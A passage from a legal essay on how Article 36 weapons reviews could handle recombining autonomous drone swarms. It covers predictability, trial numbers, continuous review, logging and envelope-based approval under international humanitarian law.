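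But the comparison with the rifle holds only if the reviewers examined both settings. Reviewers may know that a collective will swap sensors without knowing how accurately a particular radar guides a particular munition. A state could describe its system as "any sensor linked to any weapon", and then no link would count as a modification. The result would be the same as the evasion that the Duck of Minerva blogger feared, except that the state would claim to have already approved the combination.

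Article 36 requires a state to "determine" whether a weapon's use would be lawful. If the reviewers had evidence about the radar chain and found it lawful, they have made that determination, and the swap needs no new review. If they knew only that links would change, they have not made that determination for this chain, whatever the state calls the change. The state then needs either a fuller first review or a further review before it relies on the chain, unless its approval set limits that reliably cover the chain.

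Goussac and Liivoja suggest a legal basis for review that does not depend on whether a weapon is new. Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions requires states to respect and ensure respect for IHL, and it covers existing weapons as well as new ones, including after forces begin using them. They therefore consider it a more natural basis than Article 36 for reviewing systems whose functioning or expected effects may change after fielding. On their reading, a state would have to take reasonable steps to check the radar chain whether or not the swap was a modification. Buchan derives a narrower duty from common Article 1, to review weapons before forces field them.

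Common Article 1 favours Goussac and Liivoja on timing, since states undertake to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances". However, a duty to take reasonable steps does not specify how much change requires a review, so a reluctant government could argue that a particular swap needed none. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja warn against deciding such questions too narrowly or legalistically, and point to Copeland's functional review as an alternative. By that standard, a sensor that helps to identify targets would need an assessment when it joined a chain, whether or not anyone called the chain new.

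## Can a reviewer predict what a collective will do?

Reviewing a new link helps only if the reviewer can find out how the collective will behave with it. The ICRC doubts that this is possible for some swarms. Its position paper concludes that such swarms are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful weapons.

### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC demands that an autonomous weapon be understandable, predictable and explainable, but a weapon can meet some of these demands and not others. An engineer may understand every rule that a swarm follows, and be able to explain a strike afterwards from the logs, without having been able to predict it.

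The argument about swarms has four steps:

1. Complex swarms may show emergent behaviour.
2. Nobody can know for certain how such a swarm will perform. Predictions have to take the form of probabilities, which depend on the conditions that people anticipated.
3. A commander who has only these probabilities can hardly anticipate the swarm's effects, and so cannot direct it or limit its effects as IHL requires.
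4. A weapon that nobody can direct or limit in this way is indiscriminate by nature, and customary law prohibits it.

The ICRC qualifies the conclusion with the word "likely", but it compares using any autonomous weapon to firing blindly if the user cannot understand, predict or explain the weapon's output.

### Does the argument cover swarms that follow fixed rules?

The first three steps concern complex swarms in general, but the conclusion mentions only "machine learning-based" weapons. Many swarms could fall outside that description. Drones that auction tasks among themselves, for example, can follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. The description also covers some systems that do not change in flight, such as a swarm whose recognition program finished learning from examples before the mission. Yet the ICRC is most concerned about weapons whose functioning changes after an attack has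 begun.

The term "emergent behaviour" adds to the uncertainty. Buchan uses it for what a system does after acquiring new knowledge in service, but a swarm can show emergent behaviour without learning.

There are good reasons to read the conclusion broadly. The position paper's summary gives machine learning only as an example of what makes a weapon opaque, and the ICRC's proposed treaty ban would cover any autonomous weapon designed so that its effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". However, a swarm with fixed rules always responds the same way to the same inputs, so engineers can replay a failure, correct the rule and check the correction.

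However, the inputs include the moment at which each message arrives. Recall the drones that skip any target another drone has claimed. Suppose they face ten enemy vehicles and each drone picks one at random. With three drones, the network delivers every claim in time and no two drones strike the same vehicle. With eight, the network is so congested that all the claims arrive too late. The chance that at least two of the eight drones pick the same vehicle is then

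1 − (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3) / 10⁸ ≈ 98 per cent.

Trials with three drones would not have revealed this, even though the rules are simple and everyone understands them. Congestion is also a realistic problem, since Ukrainian drones have overloaded their own network.

Engineers who knew the network's capacity could have predicted the double strikes. Neither fixed rules nor emergence is therefore enough to show whether a swarm is predictable. The ICRC's reasoning seems to apply to a swarm with fixed rules only if nobody can establish how it behaves under its expected conditions of use.

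### Is a swarm less predictable than artillery?

The third step is the weakest, because armed forces lawfully use other weapons whose effects they know only as probabilities. An unguided artillery shell rarely lands exactly where the gunner aims. Suppose that half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, and that the scatter is circular and follows a bell curve. The share that lands within r metres is then

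1 − 2^(−(r/50)²).

By this calculation, 94 per cent of shells land within 100 metres of the target and 99.8 per cent within 150 metres. If a school is 150 metres from the target, the gunner knows that only about 1 shell in 500 will land at least that far away, in any direction. A reviewer can use such knowledge to set conditions on the weapon's use. Buchan quotes advice that a review of an artillery piece might tell forces not to fire at targets among or close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk.

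*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons on related grounds, arguing that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how forces use weapons. In its example, an anti-tank weapon is not unlawful just because it may mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. An attack that puts such vehicles at risk may also be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The article also points out that the law does not require artillerymen to recognise a wounded enemy as reliably as an infantryman in the same trench as that enemy.

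A gunner chooses where and when artillery strikes, but a swarm, like other sensor-triggered weapons, strikes whatever matches its target profile, anywhere in the area. *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the campaign group Article 36, describes this as the difference between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A gunner can reduce the danger to a school by moving the aim point away from it. If a swarm mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, however, the bus is in danger wherever it goes in the area.

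Naval mines and missile-defence systems also strike a "what", and the law has not banned them all, so this difference does not prove that swarms are indiscriminate by nature. Users of these weapons can still estimate the harm if they know what is in the area and how often the weapon makes mistakes. In the earlier camera example, a commander who expects two mistakes among 200 passing lorries can judge whether the expected harm is excessive without knowing which lorries the weapon will strike.

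The comparison with artillery fails when nobody has measured the collective's error rate. According to *Bombs, Bots*, a weapon's mistakes should be fairly predictable if the weapon is reliable, but the reviewer still has to establish that a collective is reliable. The invented collective has 63 combinations of sensor input and program, and each might confuse different objects, so a reviewer can infer little about the others from an error rate measured for one. Moyes wants commanders to understand everything that falls within a weapon's target profile, including things they do not intend to hit. With this collective, a commander might have to understand 63 profiles and know which of them were active.

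A state cannot excuse this ignorance by citing the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. *Bombs, Bots* explains that under this rule a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. The rule might protect an officer who relied on an error rate that later proved wrong. It protects a state that approved the collective without testing it much less, because a reviewer in peacetime can ask for more evidence.

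### How many trials would it take?

Suppose that testers run n independent trials of one chain and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chain fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If one trial fails, they need about 475 in total. A chain with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time, so many chains that meet the limit would need more than 300 trials.

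If the testers treat the collective's 252 chains as unrelated, they need

252 × 300 = 75,600

trials. At 20 trials a day, this would take more than ten years. Repeating the trials in six settings of terrain and weather raises the number to 453,600, before anyone simulates an enemy who jams the network or disguises vehicles. Testing each of the 15.8 million joint configurations separately would take about 4.7 billion trials.

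Live testing on this scale is not feasible for expensive munitions. Air University's *How to Derive Confidence in Reliability in Low-Density Critical Assets* describes US Air Force weapons that have been tested about once a year. Stocks of some are now so small that several years may pass without a live release.

Cheap drones produce far more data. Fink and Westlake put the number of combat missions supported by Swarmer's software at more than 100,000, which exceeds 75,600. But those missions were not independent trials of one unchanging system. The drones may have used a few configurations thousands of times and others never, and the software may have changed between missions. Combat data also arrives too late for a review that a state must complete before fielding the weapon.

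Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why an AI system distinguishes accurately between civilians and combatants, its success in tests may be "more luck than judgement". If the chain fails more than 1 per cent of the time, it is unlikely to succeed 300 times in a row by chance. But the program may have succeeded because of some feature of the test range, as the program that told wolves from huskies relied on snow, and more trials on the same range would not reveal this.

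The ICRC adds that war makes autonomous weapons less reliable than in peacetime. Enemies hack and deceive them, and they may interact in unforeseen ways with other weapons, including the enemy's. Calculations based on trials do not account for conditions that the trials left out.

### What could reduce the number of trials?

Testers can avoid most of the 75,600 trials by making assumptions about how the chains are related. Limiting which parts may connect would also leave fewer chains to test.

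| Approach | Live trials in the example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Test every chain | 75,600 | None about how the chains are related |
| Test recognition and munitions separately | 20,100 | No failure arises from joining them |
| Group chains by program and munition | 3,600 | The 21 sensor inputs in each group perform alike |
| Test the ten worst chains | 3,000 | Engineers know which chains are worst |
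| Simulate | However many are needed to validate the model | The model includes every interaction that matters |

Testers could test recognition and munitions separately, with 300 trials for each of the 63 combinations of sensor input and program, and 300 for each of the 4 munitions. But these tests would miss the problem in the earlier example of the moving lorry, where a slow program sent old coordinates to an accurate munition. They would also show less about the reliability of the whole chain, because if recognition and the munition may each fail in up to 1 per cent of cases, the chain may fail in nearly 2 per cent.

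Testers can group chains by their pairing of program and munition, which gives 12 groups. If they run 300 trials for each pairing and divide them among its 21 sensor inputs, each chain gets only about 14. A chain that fails 10 per cent of the time, ten times the limit, has a 23 per cent chance of completing 14 trials without a failure. Grouping is safest when engineers have a physical reason to expect similar results from the chains in a group, for instance because two cameras are the same model.

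Testing a collective in the worst conditions helps predict how it will perform in easier ones when performance declines steadily as conditions get harder. Camera images get steadily worse as the light fades, so a collective that identifies vehicles correctly at dusk, in rain and at maximum range will probably do so at noon nearby. Interactions between drones may not follow such a pattern. A network might work with 3 drones and with 25, if engineers gave larger groups a different way of sharing messages, but fail with 8. Enemies will also look for worst cases that the testers overlooked. Buchan mentions that someone could alter the appearance of a school bus so that software classifies it as a military vehicle.

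Reviewers can take some of their scenarios from a manual prepared by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). It contains realistic air, land and naval scenarios for autonomous weapons, with questions about compliance with IHL, and is intended partly for states with limited modelling capabilities. Such scenarios can help reviewers decide what to test, but they cannot show how often a particular collective will fail.

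**Simulation.** If each run takes a minute, 100 computers can complete 75,600 runs in about 13 hours. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit research corporation, finds complex simulations valuable when safety or the size of the test range severely limits live trials. But it insists that testers validate models of several interacting systems before relying on them. If a model left out network congestion, a group of eight drones would look as safe as a group of three, no matter how many times the testers ran it.

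Good results on artificial data have misled testers before. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on the legal and engineering sides of weapons reviews, cites a 2008 report by two US defence advisory boards on automatic target recognition. The systems had worked in the laboratory but were unreliable in the field with real data. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, so the report can't be used to estimate current error rates. It is still a good reason to compare simulated results with live trials that the builders have not used to adjust the model.

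Combining these methods would probably work better than using one. Testers could simulate all 252 chains, run live trials of those with the worst results, and then run live trials of others chosen at random to check for problems the simulation did not show. This could support a judgement about a collective whose parts and rules stay the same. Reviewers would still lack the certainty that the ICRC finds missing in its second step, as they already do with artillery.

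### Can anyone test a weapon that keeps learning?

Trials are evidence only about the version that the testers used. If a weapon learns during operations, a reviewer who wants to approve it in advance has to anticipate:

- every event that could lead it to change its behaviour
- the change that its learning software would then make
- whether the new behaviour would still be lawful.

A reviewer almost certainly cannot test every combination, because there are too many. There may even be too many to estimate confidently how likely the weapon is to stay within the law. Advance review may therefore be infeasible except for weapons that can learn only within very tight limits.

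IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* calls it impossible to retest systems that are constantly learning. This is slightly too strong, because engineers could copy the program and test the copy, though the weapon would keep changing during the test. If 20 drones learned separately, there would soon be 20 versions of the program, and if one passed its tests, that would not show that the others were safe.

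The ICRC's argument is strongest when a weapon's program learns freely in combat, because last month's error rate may be a poor guide to today's. A gun's scatter may also change as the barrel wears, but engineers know roughly how it will grow. The case for calling a freely learning weapon indiscriminate by nature is much better than the case against a swarm with fixed rules.

### How reliable does a collective have to be?

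No rule of IHL sets the 1 per cent limit used in these calculations. Lawyers have proposed that a machine should perform at least as well as a trained human, that it should do better where possible, or that the required reliability should depend on the effects of a failure.

*Bombs, Bots* supports a standard for recognising uniforms comparable to that of a human combatant in a similar situation. But the law does not give humans a numerical standard either. *New capabilities in warfare* identifies three approaches: the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used reasonable belief, at least two states require reasonable certainty in their rules of engagement, and a widely used handbook on such rules suggests identifying the target by sight or by certain technical means.

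A tester would have to measure how often trained people make mistakes, and would first have to choose which people to measure, because an infantryman who can see the enemy's face should make fewer mistakes than a pilot. If a human crew misidentified 2 per cent of vehicles, the tester could show that a chain was at least as good with about 150 trials without a failure. Showing that it made half as many mistakes would take about 300 such trials.

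Matching the human average may not be enough for a collective, because its parts can all make the same mistake. Suppose that four munitions each have a 1 per cent chance of striking the wrong vehicle. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four go wrong together is

0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million.

If all four rely on the same program and the same misleading image, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but in the second they come in groups of four, which a reviewer who looked only at the average would miss.

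The third approach takes account of how much harm a failure does. IEET notes that analysts often measure risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, and that an autonomous machine gun can do far less damage than an autonomous system that launches ballistic missiles. In the invented collective, suppose that a mistaken strike harms one civilian with the smallest munition and 20 with the largest. To keep the expected harm equal, a 1 per cent limit for the smallest munition becomes 0.05 per cent for the largest. Each chain with the largest munition then needs

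3 / 0.0005 = 6,000

trials without a failure, and the 63 chains that use it need 378,000. This approach fits the rules on proportionality and precaution best, since both depend on the expected harm. It also demands the most evidence about the munitions that are most expensive to test.

Human operators could provide some of the reliability. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics are wrong to look only at the reliability of the systems. An operator who rejects half of a program's mistaken targets halves the number of wrongful strikes. But ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* explains that a supervisor needs an understanding of the situation, enough time to intervene and a working link or control. It also warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much. A collective that relinks within seconds leaves little time to intervene,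 so testers would have to include the operator in the trials to find out how many mistakes the operator catches.

If the evidence is still inadequate, Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is predictable, explainable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to operation under direct human control at all times. If those restrictions are impossible or insufficient, the reviewer may conclude that the state cannot lawfully deploy the system. On this approach, a reviewer can refuse a collective because the experts cannot show how it will behave, without having to prove that it will behave unlawfully or that every swarm is indiscriminate by nature.

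## Can review continue after a system enters service?

Tests before fielding cannot cover everything a collective may do in service, so several lawyers propose continuous review, in which monitoring and repeated legal assessment continue after fielding. For this to work, a state must decide what its forces record, who examines the records, what prompts action and who can suspend the system.

Some states already review weapons again after approving them. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, report that the Dutch advisory commission can approve a weapon on condition that it reviews the weapon again after a set period. It can also reopen an opinion at any time, and one such review in 2015 led to extensive changes. Belgium can repeat the whole procedure for a weapon if new information might affect the legal advice.

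Reviews held on fixed dates or prompted by new information would not reliably detect when a collective recombines its functions. A fixed date may come months after the collective has begun to use a new chain of functions, and new information can prompt a review only if somebody in the field notices the chain and reports it.

### Australia's three stages

Copeland proposed in his thesis that states review an autonomous weapon throughout its life, in three stages. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024) sets out what each stage should achieve:

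1. In the informative stage, lawyers tell the people who design the weapon what the law requires of it.
2. In the determinative stage, reviewers decide whether the weapon is lawful, before anyone uses it in armed conflict.
3. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in use.

In the first stage of reviewing a collective, lawyers might ask engineers to make the software reject old coordinates. In the second, reviewers might approve some chains and refuse others. In the third, somebody would compare the chains that forces use with the approved ones.

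Copeland describes the governance stage briefly and does not say who does the monitoring. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) supplies some of the missing procedure. An identifiable "Accountable Officer", such as a capability manager, is responsible for each AI system in its current state. The officer must document the system's risks and limitations, monitor how people detect and correct unintended harm, and brief the next officer before handing over. The policy also calls for reviews after incidents, and for legal advice on whether an Article 36 review is needed at any point in the life cycle.

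The policy does not name anyone who can suspend a fielded system. A commander can stop using a collective in one unit, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but other units would keep using the same software. The Accountable Officer seems a natural choice to order a wider suspension, because this officer already has to know the system's limits.

Recombination makes it harder to identify the responsible officer. If a collective uses a scout drone from another programme for four minutes, one officer is responsible for the drone and another for the munition it guides. The policy requires a documented handover when a system moves from one stage of its life to the next, such as from acquisition into service. It has no equivalent requirement for when software links two systems during a mission.

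### Runtime verification

In engineering, "runtime verification" means checking a program against its specification while it runs. A 2021 proposal turned this into a form of legal review. The state first certifies the system for a limited set of scenarios and openly accepts that its tests were incomplete. The developers then monitor the system in operation and report to regulators, who can re-evaluate it and order corrections. This approach is attractive because the evidence comes from real conditions and commanders keep some control over a system they cannot fully predict.

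Some departures from the certificate are easy to detect. If the state has certified a collective for daytime attacks in open country, a clock and a map are enough to show that it is operating at night or in a town. A list of approved chains can show that a sensor is sending data to the wrong munition.

Mistaken identifications are much harder to detect, because someone has to find out what the target really was. Take the earlier example of a collective whose camera chain mistakes 1 in 100 civilian lorries for troop carriers, while its radar chain mistakes 4 in 100. Suppose that nobody has measured the radar chain, and that the developers set an alarm to sound when a chain makes three mistakes among 100 lorries. The chance that the radar chain sets it off is

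1 − (0.96¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.04² × 0.96⁹⁸) ≈ 77 per cent.

The camera chain would set off a false alarm about 8 per cent of the time, so the alarm is reasonably good at telling the two apart. But if the drones strike without confirmation, the alarm cannot sound until they have struck three civilian lorries. If an operator has to confirm every target, the alarm can count the targets that the operator rejects, and it may sound before anyone is hurt. Human confirmation therefore makes both monitoring and individual strikes safer, though the alarm will miss any mistake that the operator also misses.

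Developers also need to know what to look for. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, criticise the British defence ministry's main guidance on AI, which has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones. Its passages on assurance, the work of showing that a system performs as it should, do not mention the law. A company that followed this guidance could report how often its software recognised tanks without reporting how often it mistook ambulances for tanks.

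Sari and Evans add that the law of armed conflict does not oblige companies to ensure that their products comply. A government that wants useful reports would have to require them by contract, and would be wise to check them, since a developer has an interest in good results. Britain has reason to settle this soon because it is allocating more than £1 billion to a "Digital Targeting Web" that will connect sensors, platforms and weapons so that forces can make and carry out targeting decisions faster.

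### An enemy puts tyres on its tanks

In McKee and Colclough's scenario in Articles of War, an enemy disguises its tanks with tyres, which forces a software update within hours. The scenario tests how fast a review can be. The enemy can keep changing the disguise, so one quick update will not be enough.

Substantial updates currently go to the US Army's National Security Law Division for legal review. McKee and Colclough's three proposals would each divide that work differently between the field and headquarters.

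| Proposal | Who would review the update | What headquarters would still do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review | The unit's own legal adviser | Give final approval as the system matures | The adviser may not understand the software |
| Review at theatre level | Lawyers at the regional command | Carry out one overarching review of the base system beforehand | The first review may not have foreseen this kind of change |
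| Fast-track board | A board within the National Security Law Division | Everything, but with urgent cases first | A shorter wait for one update means a longer wait for another |

Under the proposal, the Army would delegate more of the legal review in wartime than in peacetime. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft a review while soldiers experiment with a system, and the central division would complete it after the Army bought the system. During a named combat operation, lower levels of command could approve more on their own.

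The overarching review looks the most useful of the three for collectives. Headquarters could carry out a single review of the munitions, the connecting software and the general plan for using them, and specify the tests that every update has to pass. The theatre's lawyers would then only have to decide whether the tyre update passes them.

The board would help least if updates kept arriving faster than it could review them. Suppose the enemy changes its disguise every two days, each change leads to an update, and the board needs five days for each review. After 30 days, the board has received 15 updates and reviewed six. Screening software can make sure those six are the most important, but nine are still waiting, and some of them concern disguises the enemy has already abandoned.

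A central office can still be fast. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, when forces develop or alter weapons quickly in response to events on the battlefield, British lawyers review them "orally if necessary" and follow up with formal advice. The same specialists carry out ordinary reviews. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that if Belgium's commission cannot meet in time, legal advisers may assess whether the law forbids any use of the weapon. The two authors give the example of a force that needs to use another state's ammunition during an operation, which could easily happen in a coalition whose systems are linked.

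Testing may take longer than the legal opinion. In the invented collective, each recognition program can receive 21 different sensor inputs. If testers want 300 trials of the updated program with each input, they need

21 × 300 = 6,300

trials. At 20 live trials a day, this would take 315 days. On recorded images, at ten a second, it would take ten and a half minutes. A review within hours is therefore possible only if somebody has already collected suitable images from every sensor, including pictures of farm trailers loaded with tyres. Even then, the images test only recognition. They would not reveal that the update had slowed the program down, so that munitions received old coordinates.

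In the tyre scenario, a delay mainly reduces military effectiveness. The old software misses disguised tanks, but the disguise does not make it more likely to strike civilians, and soldiers can still pick out the tanks themselves. If refugees begin to flee in old army lorries, however, software that passed its review last month may now target them. Stopping use of the software is then urgent, and requires no new approval. A sensible procedure would let a fairly junior officer suspend a system on weak evidence, and require stronger evidence and a more senior decision to resume its use.

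### Do lawyers in the field know enough?

Buchan doubts that lawyers in the field, who also lack technical knowledge, know enough international law for every review. Buchan thinks a diverse team of international lawyers working away from the field may be the only way to correctly answer hard questions, such as how far privacy limits the surveillance of a city.

Practice with cyber tools suggests a more relaxed view. Vestner and Borgesano write in a Lieber Institute post that cyber reviews tend to be less formal, and that a review by the military lawyers advising the commander of a specific operation may be enough. Buchan notes that most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts also accepted such advice in place of a formal review.

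But the comparison is weaker for software that many units share. A lawyer's mistake about a cyber tool usually affects one operation, whereas a mistake about an update to a recognition program may affect every drone in the army. A unit's lawyer could reasonably approve the update for that unit for a few days while specialists decide whether other units should receive it.

Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divide reviews by the size of the change. A field review that builds on earlier reviews could deal with small operational changes. Larger ones, such as adding machine learning or improving the software's ability to reason about context, might need analysis at the strategic level of government. This answers much of Buchan's objection about breadth, because specialists will already have dealt with privacy and the other difficult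 questions, and the lawyer in the field only has to check whether the update changes any of their answers.

The lawyer would still need test results to tell a small change from a large one. The tyre update may add only a few thousand pictures to the training data, but it could make the program select farm trailers.

The technical objection is harder to answer, but two British practices would help. Reviewers send each draft to the procurement team to confirm that the lawyer has understood the system, and a second lawyer then signs the advice. A field lawyer could do the same when a secure link is working. The advice also lists in footnotes the trials and other evidence behind its conclusions, so a later reader can see which version of the weapon the lawyers assessed.

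Participants in the 2023 Sydney meeting wanted the users of an autonomous weapon and their legal advisers to know the conditions for which reviewers had approved it. Otherwise, an adviser cannot tell whether a new situation calls for another review or only ordinary operational advice. For a collective, those conditions should include the approved chains.

### How late can a review be?

All the stages that Article 36 mentions come before use in combat, so a review held after a weapon has changed its behaviour may come too late to prevent the harm the article is meant to prevent. On Buchan's reading, the article requires such a review only if the change is material.

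One way to reconcile repeated reviews with prevention is for the reviewer to assess, each time, both how the weapon behaves now and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. If the reviewer can be confident that the weapon will not go beyond this, every behaviour will have been reviewed before it occurs, and the series as a whole satisfies Article 36. The more dangerous the behaviour a weapon might learn, the less it is allowed to learn between reviews.

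Suppose a recognition program mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for troop carriers, and the reviewers will tolerate 1.5 per cent. The engineers have limited its learning so that the error rate can rise by at most a tenth each week. After four weeks the rate could be

1 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46 per cent,

and after five it could be 1.61 per cent. The next review has to take place within four weeks. If the rate could rise by a tenth each day, the reviewers would have four days. If nobody can say how fast it might rise, no interval is safe, and the state should not let the program learn in combat.

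The same reasoning leads to a stricter requirement for recombination. Learning moves a program gradually away from the version that passed its review, but a collective can switch to a very different chain in seconds. It can form any of its possible chains before the next review, even if that review is tomorrow, so more frequent reviews are not enough. Reviewers have to assess every chain the collective can form, or engineers have to block the chains that have not been assessed.

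Reviewing weapons that learn on board also raises practical problems. Reviewers may not be able to reach drones in a combat zone, and each drone may have learned something different. If checking one drone takes an hour, checking 500 takes about three weeks of nonstop work, during which the first ones go on learning. Researchers are working on systems that report their own changes, which would show when a new review might be necessary. A simpler solution is to collect the data the drones have recorded, use it to retrain one program, review that program and install it on all of them. This gives lawyers a single version to examine, though the drones adapt more slowly.

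### Which changes can a review catch before harm?

Published evidence on the speed of reviews is poor. McKee and Colclough contrast hours with weeks or months to describe how soon forces need an update, but they do not say how long any actual review took, and states do not appear to publish such figures. If a central review took one week, it would take 28 times as long as a unit could wait for an update it needed in six hours. Even a ten-minute telephone call would be too slow for a link that forms and leads to a strike within 30 seconds.

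| Change | Usual speed | What a review can do before harm | What may emerge only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical drone takes over a role | Seconds | Check in advance that the drones run the same software | A fault in one particular drone |
| A new link between existing parts | Seconds | Assess the chain in advance | How a chain performs that nobody tested |
| Emergent behaviour | As fast as the parts interact | Watch for warning signs, such as late messages | An interaction that nobody thought of measuring |
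| Retraining between missions | Hours or longer | Test the new version before installing it | Mistakes that the test images did not provoke |
| Learning on board | Continuous | Limit what a drone can learn before the next review | What each drone has in fact learned |

Continuous review works best for retraining, because people decide when to install the new version and can wait for the review to finish. For faster changes, a lawyer can act only before or after the mission.

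Monitoring can sometimes warn of emergent behaviour. The drones described earlier skip any target another drone has claimed, but can strike the same vehicle twice when claims arrive late. If claims took 0.2 seconds to arrive with three drones, one second with five and three seconds with six, the trend would be a good reason not to send eight, even if no double strike had yet occurred. The operator would see this trend only if the drones recorded how long their messages took.

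### What does a collective have to log?

After a strike on the wrong vehicle, investigators need to know which sensor, program and munition were connected at that moment, and why. No state appears to have published a logging rule for collectives. The Australian Department of Defence comes fairly close by requiring that people can trace the relationship between an AI system's inputs and its outputs. In a collective, one program's output may be another's input, so investigators have to be able to follow the whole chain. To do so, they would need:

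- the identity of every connected part, with the version of its software
- each link and each role, with the time at which it began and ended
- the reason for each change, such as a failed sensor or the winning bid in an auction of tasks
- the time at which each message left one craft and reached another
- the sensor data and what the recognition program made of it
- what the operator saw, and what the operator approved or rejected
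- a copy of the program's internal settings, if it learns on board.

Accurate times in the log matter as much as the links. In the example of the moving lorry, the strike missed by 200 metres because the coordinates were 20 seconds old. If the clocks on the sensor and the munition differ by 20 seconds, the log may show the coordinates as current, and investigators will then look for a fault in the munition. To explain a double strike, investigators need the clocks to agree to within a fraction of a second, because they have to establish whether a claim arrived before or after the second drone attacked.

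The log should also cover vehicles that the collective identified but did not strike. With a record of strikes alone, reviewers could not calculate an error rate, because they would not know whether the collective made three mistakes among ten lorries or among a thousand.

Attack drones usually destroy themselves along with their logs, so other craft have to keep copies. This is easier than it sounds, at least for the configuration. The invented collective has 15,752,961 joint configurations, and 24 bits, or three bytes, can distinguish

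2²⁴ = 16,777,216

of them. Even with times, software versions and reasons, a record of each change might take 100 bytes. A collective that swapped sensors 40 times in a day would produce 4,000 bytes, which it could send even over a badly jammed network. A single camera image may take two million bytes. Investigators can therefore expect to learn which chain carried out a strike more often than they can expect to see what its sensor saw.

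Reviewers can also use the logs when nothing has gone wrong. Sanders and Copeland suggest a matrix that records how well a weapon meets each rule of IHL under various conditions. For example, a drone might recognise a military objective from 300 metres in clear air but only from 30 metres through smoke. If the state adds the chain to each entry in the matrix, software can compare the day's log with the matrix and list every strike that has no matching entry. A reviewer could work through that list the same evening and ask the officer responsible to suspend any chain that should not have been in use.

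If an allied drone supplies the coordinates, the firing state's records may be incomplete. The firing state can record when the coordinates arrived, but only the ally knows which software produced them and from what image. Unless the two governments agree beforehand to exchange logs, the reviewer may be unable to find out whether an error began with the ally's sensor.

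## Can a review approve limits instead of a fixed configuration?

Logs cannot stop a collective from forming an unreviewed chain, so reviewers have to assess every chain beforehand or engineers have to block any chain reviewers have not assessed. Envelope-based review combines the two. The state assesses and approves a bounded set of configurations and conditions of use, called the envelope. The collective can recombine freely inside it, and engineers block chains that fall outside it.

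### What would reviewers have to show?

Call the set of limits E. It states which configurations the collective may take and in what conditions forces may use it, for instance in daylight and open country. Before approving E, reviewers need evidence for two conditions:

1. Coverage: every configuration that the collective can reach under E is lawful in every condition that E permits, to a stated confidence.
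2. Containment: the collective cannot leave E, or it stops safely if it does.

Coverage is little use without containment, because nobody knows what the collective will do once it strays outside the limits. Containment also needs coverage, since otherwise engineers could be keeping the collective inside limits that nobody has shown to be lawful.

A collective can reach some configurations through a series of losses. For example, its designers may intend it to switch from a camera to a radar, but if the radar then fails, the software may fall back on a thermal sensor that the designers regarded as a spare. Reviewers have to test that sequence unless engineers block it.

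The approved limits must also cover changes that leave every link between components in place. Drones can strike the same vehicle twice when their network is congested, so the limits need to include a maximum number of drones or a maximum message delay. If the software learns on board, the limits must either freeze its settings or restrict how far they can move before the next review.

A reviewer cannot decide months ahead whether an attack on a particular bridge will be proportionate. Coverage therefore requires that forces can use each configuration lawfully throughout the conditions in E. This requirement is close to the ICRC's test for indiscriminate weapons. The commander still has to judge each operation and may set tighter limits, such as restricting the system to one valley for two hours.

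### Where does the idea come from?

Reviewers already approve weapons within limits. According to the ICRC's guidance, a use can be "unlawful only under certain conditions". Under Australia's guide, which Buchan quotes, a reviewer can find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". In one of Buchan's examples, a reviewer approves an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures or vehicles where nobody is present.

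Such conditions normally bind people, but under an envelope the machine must help ensure they are met, so the reviewer has to check that it can.

Several writers have proposed parts of this for weapons. Moyes's paper for the campaign group Article 36 uses the word "envelope" for the time and space in which a weapon senses, analyses and applies force without human engagement. The ICRC argues that users can assess all possible strikes in advance only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings reduce the number of possible outcomes. The military lawyer William Boothby proposed a form of coverage for weapons that learn, writing in 2018 that testing should establish what limits the learning and whether every possible result would comply with the targeting rules.

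Containment also has precursors. A 1907 convention required naval contact mines to be designed to become harmless once their user lost control of them. Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should end it or request further input (Firlej and Taeihagh 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). In 2018 the Office of the US Secretary of Defense recommended an architecture that restricts complex adaptive systems at run time to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors".

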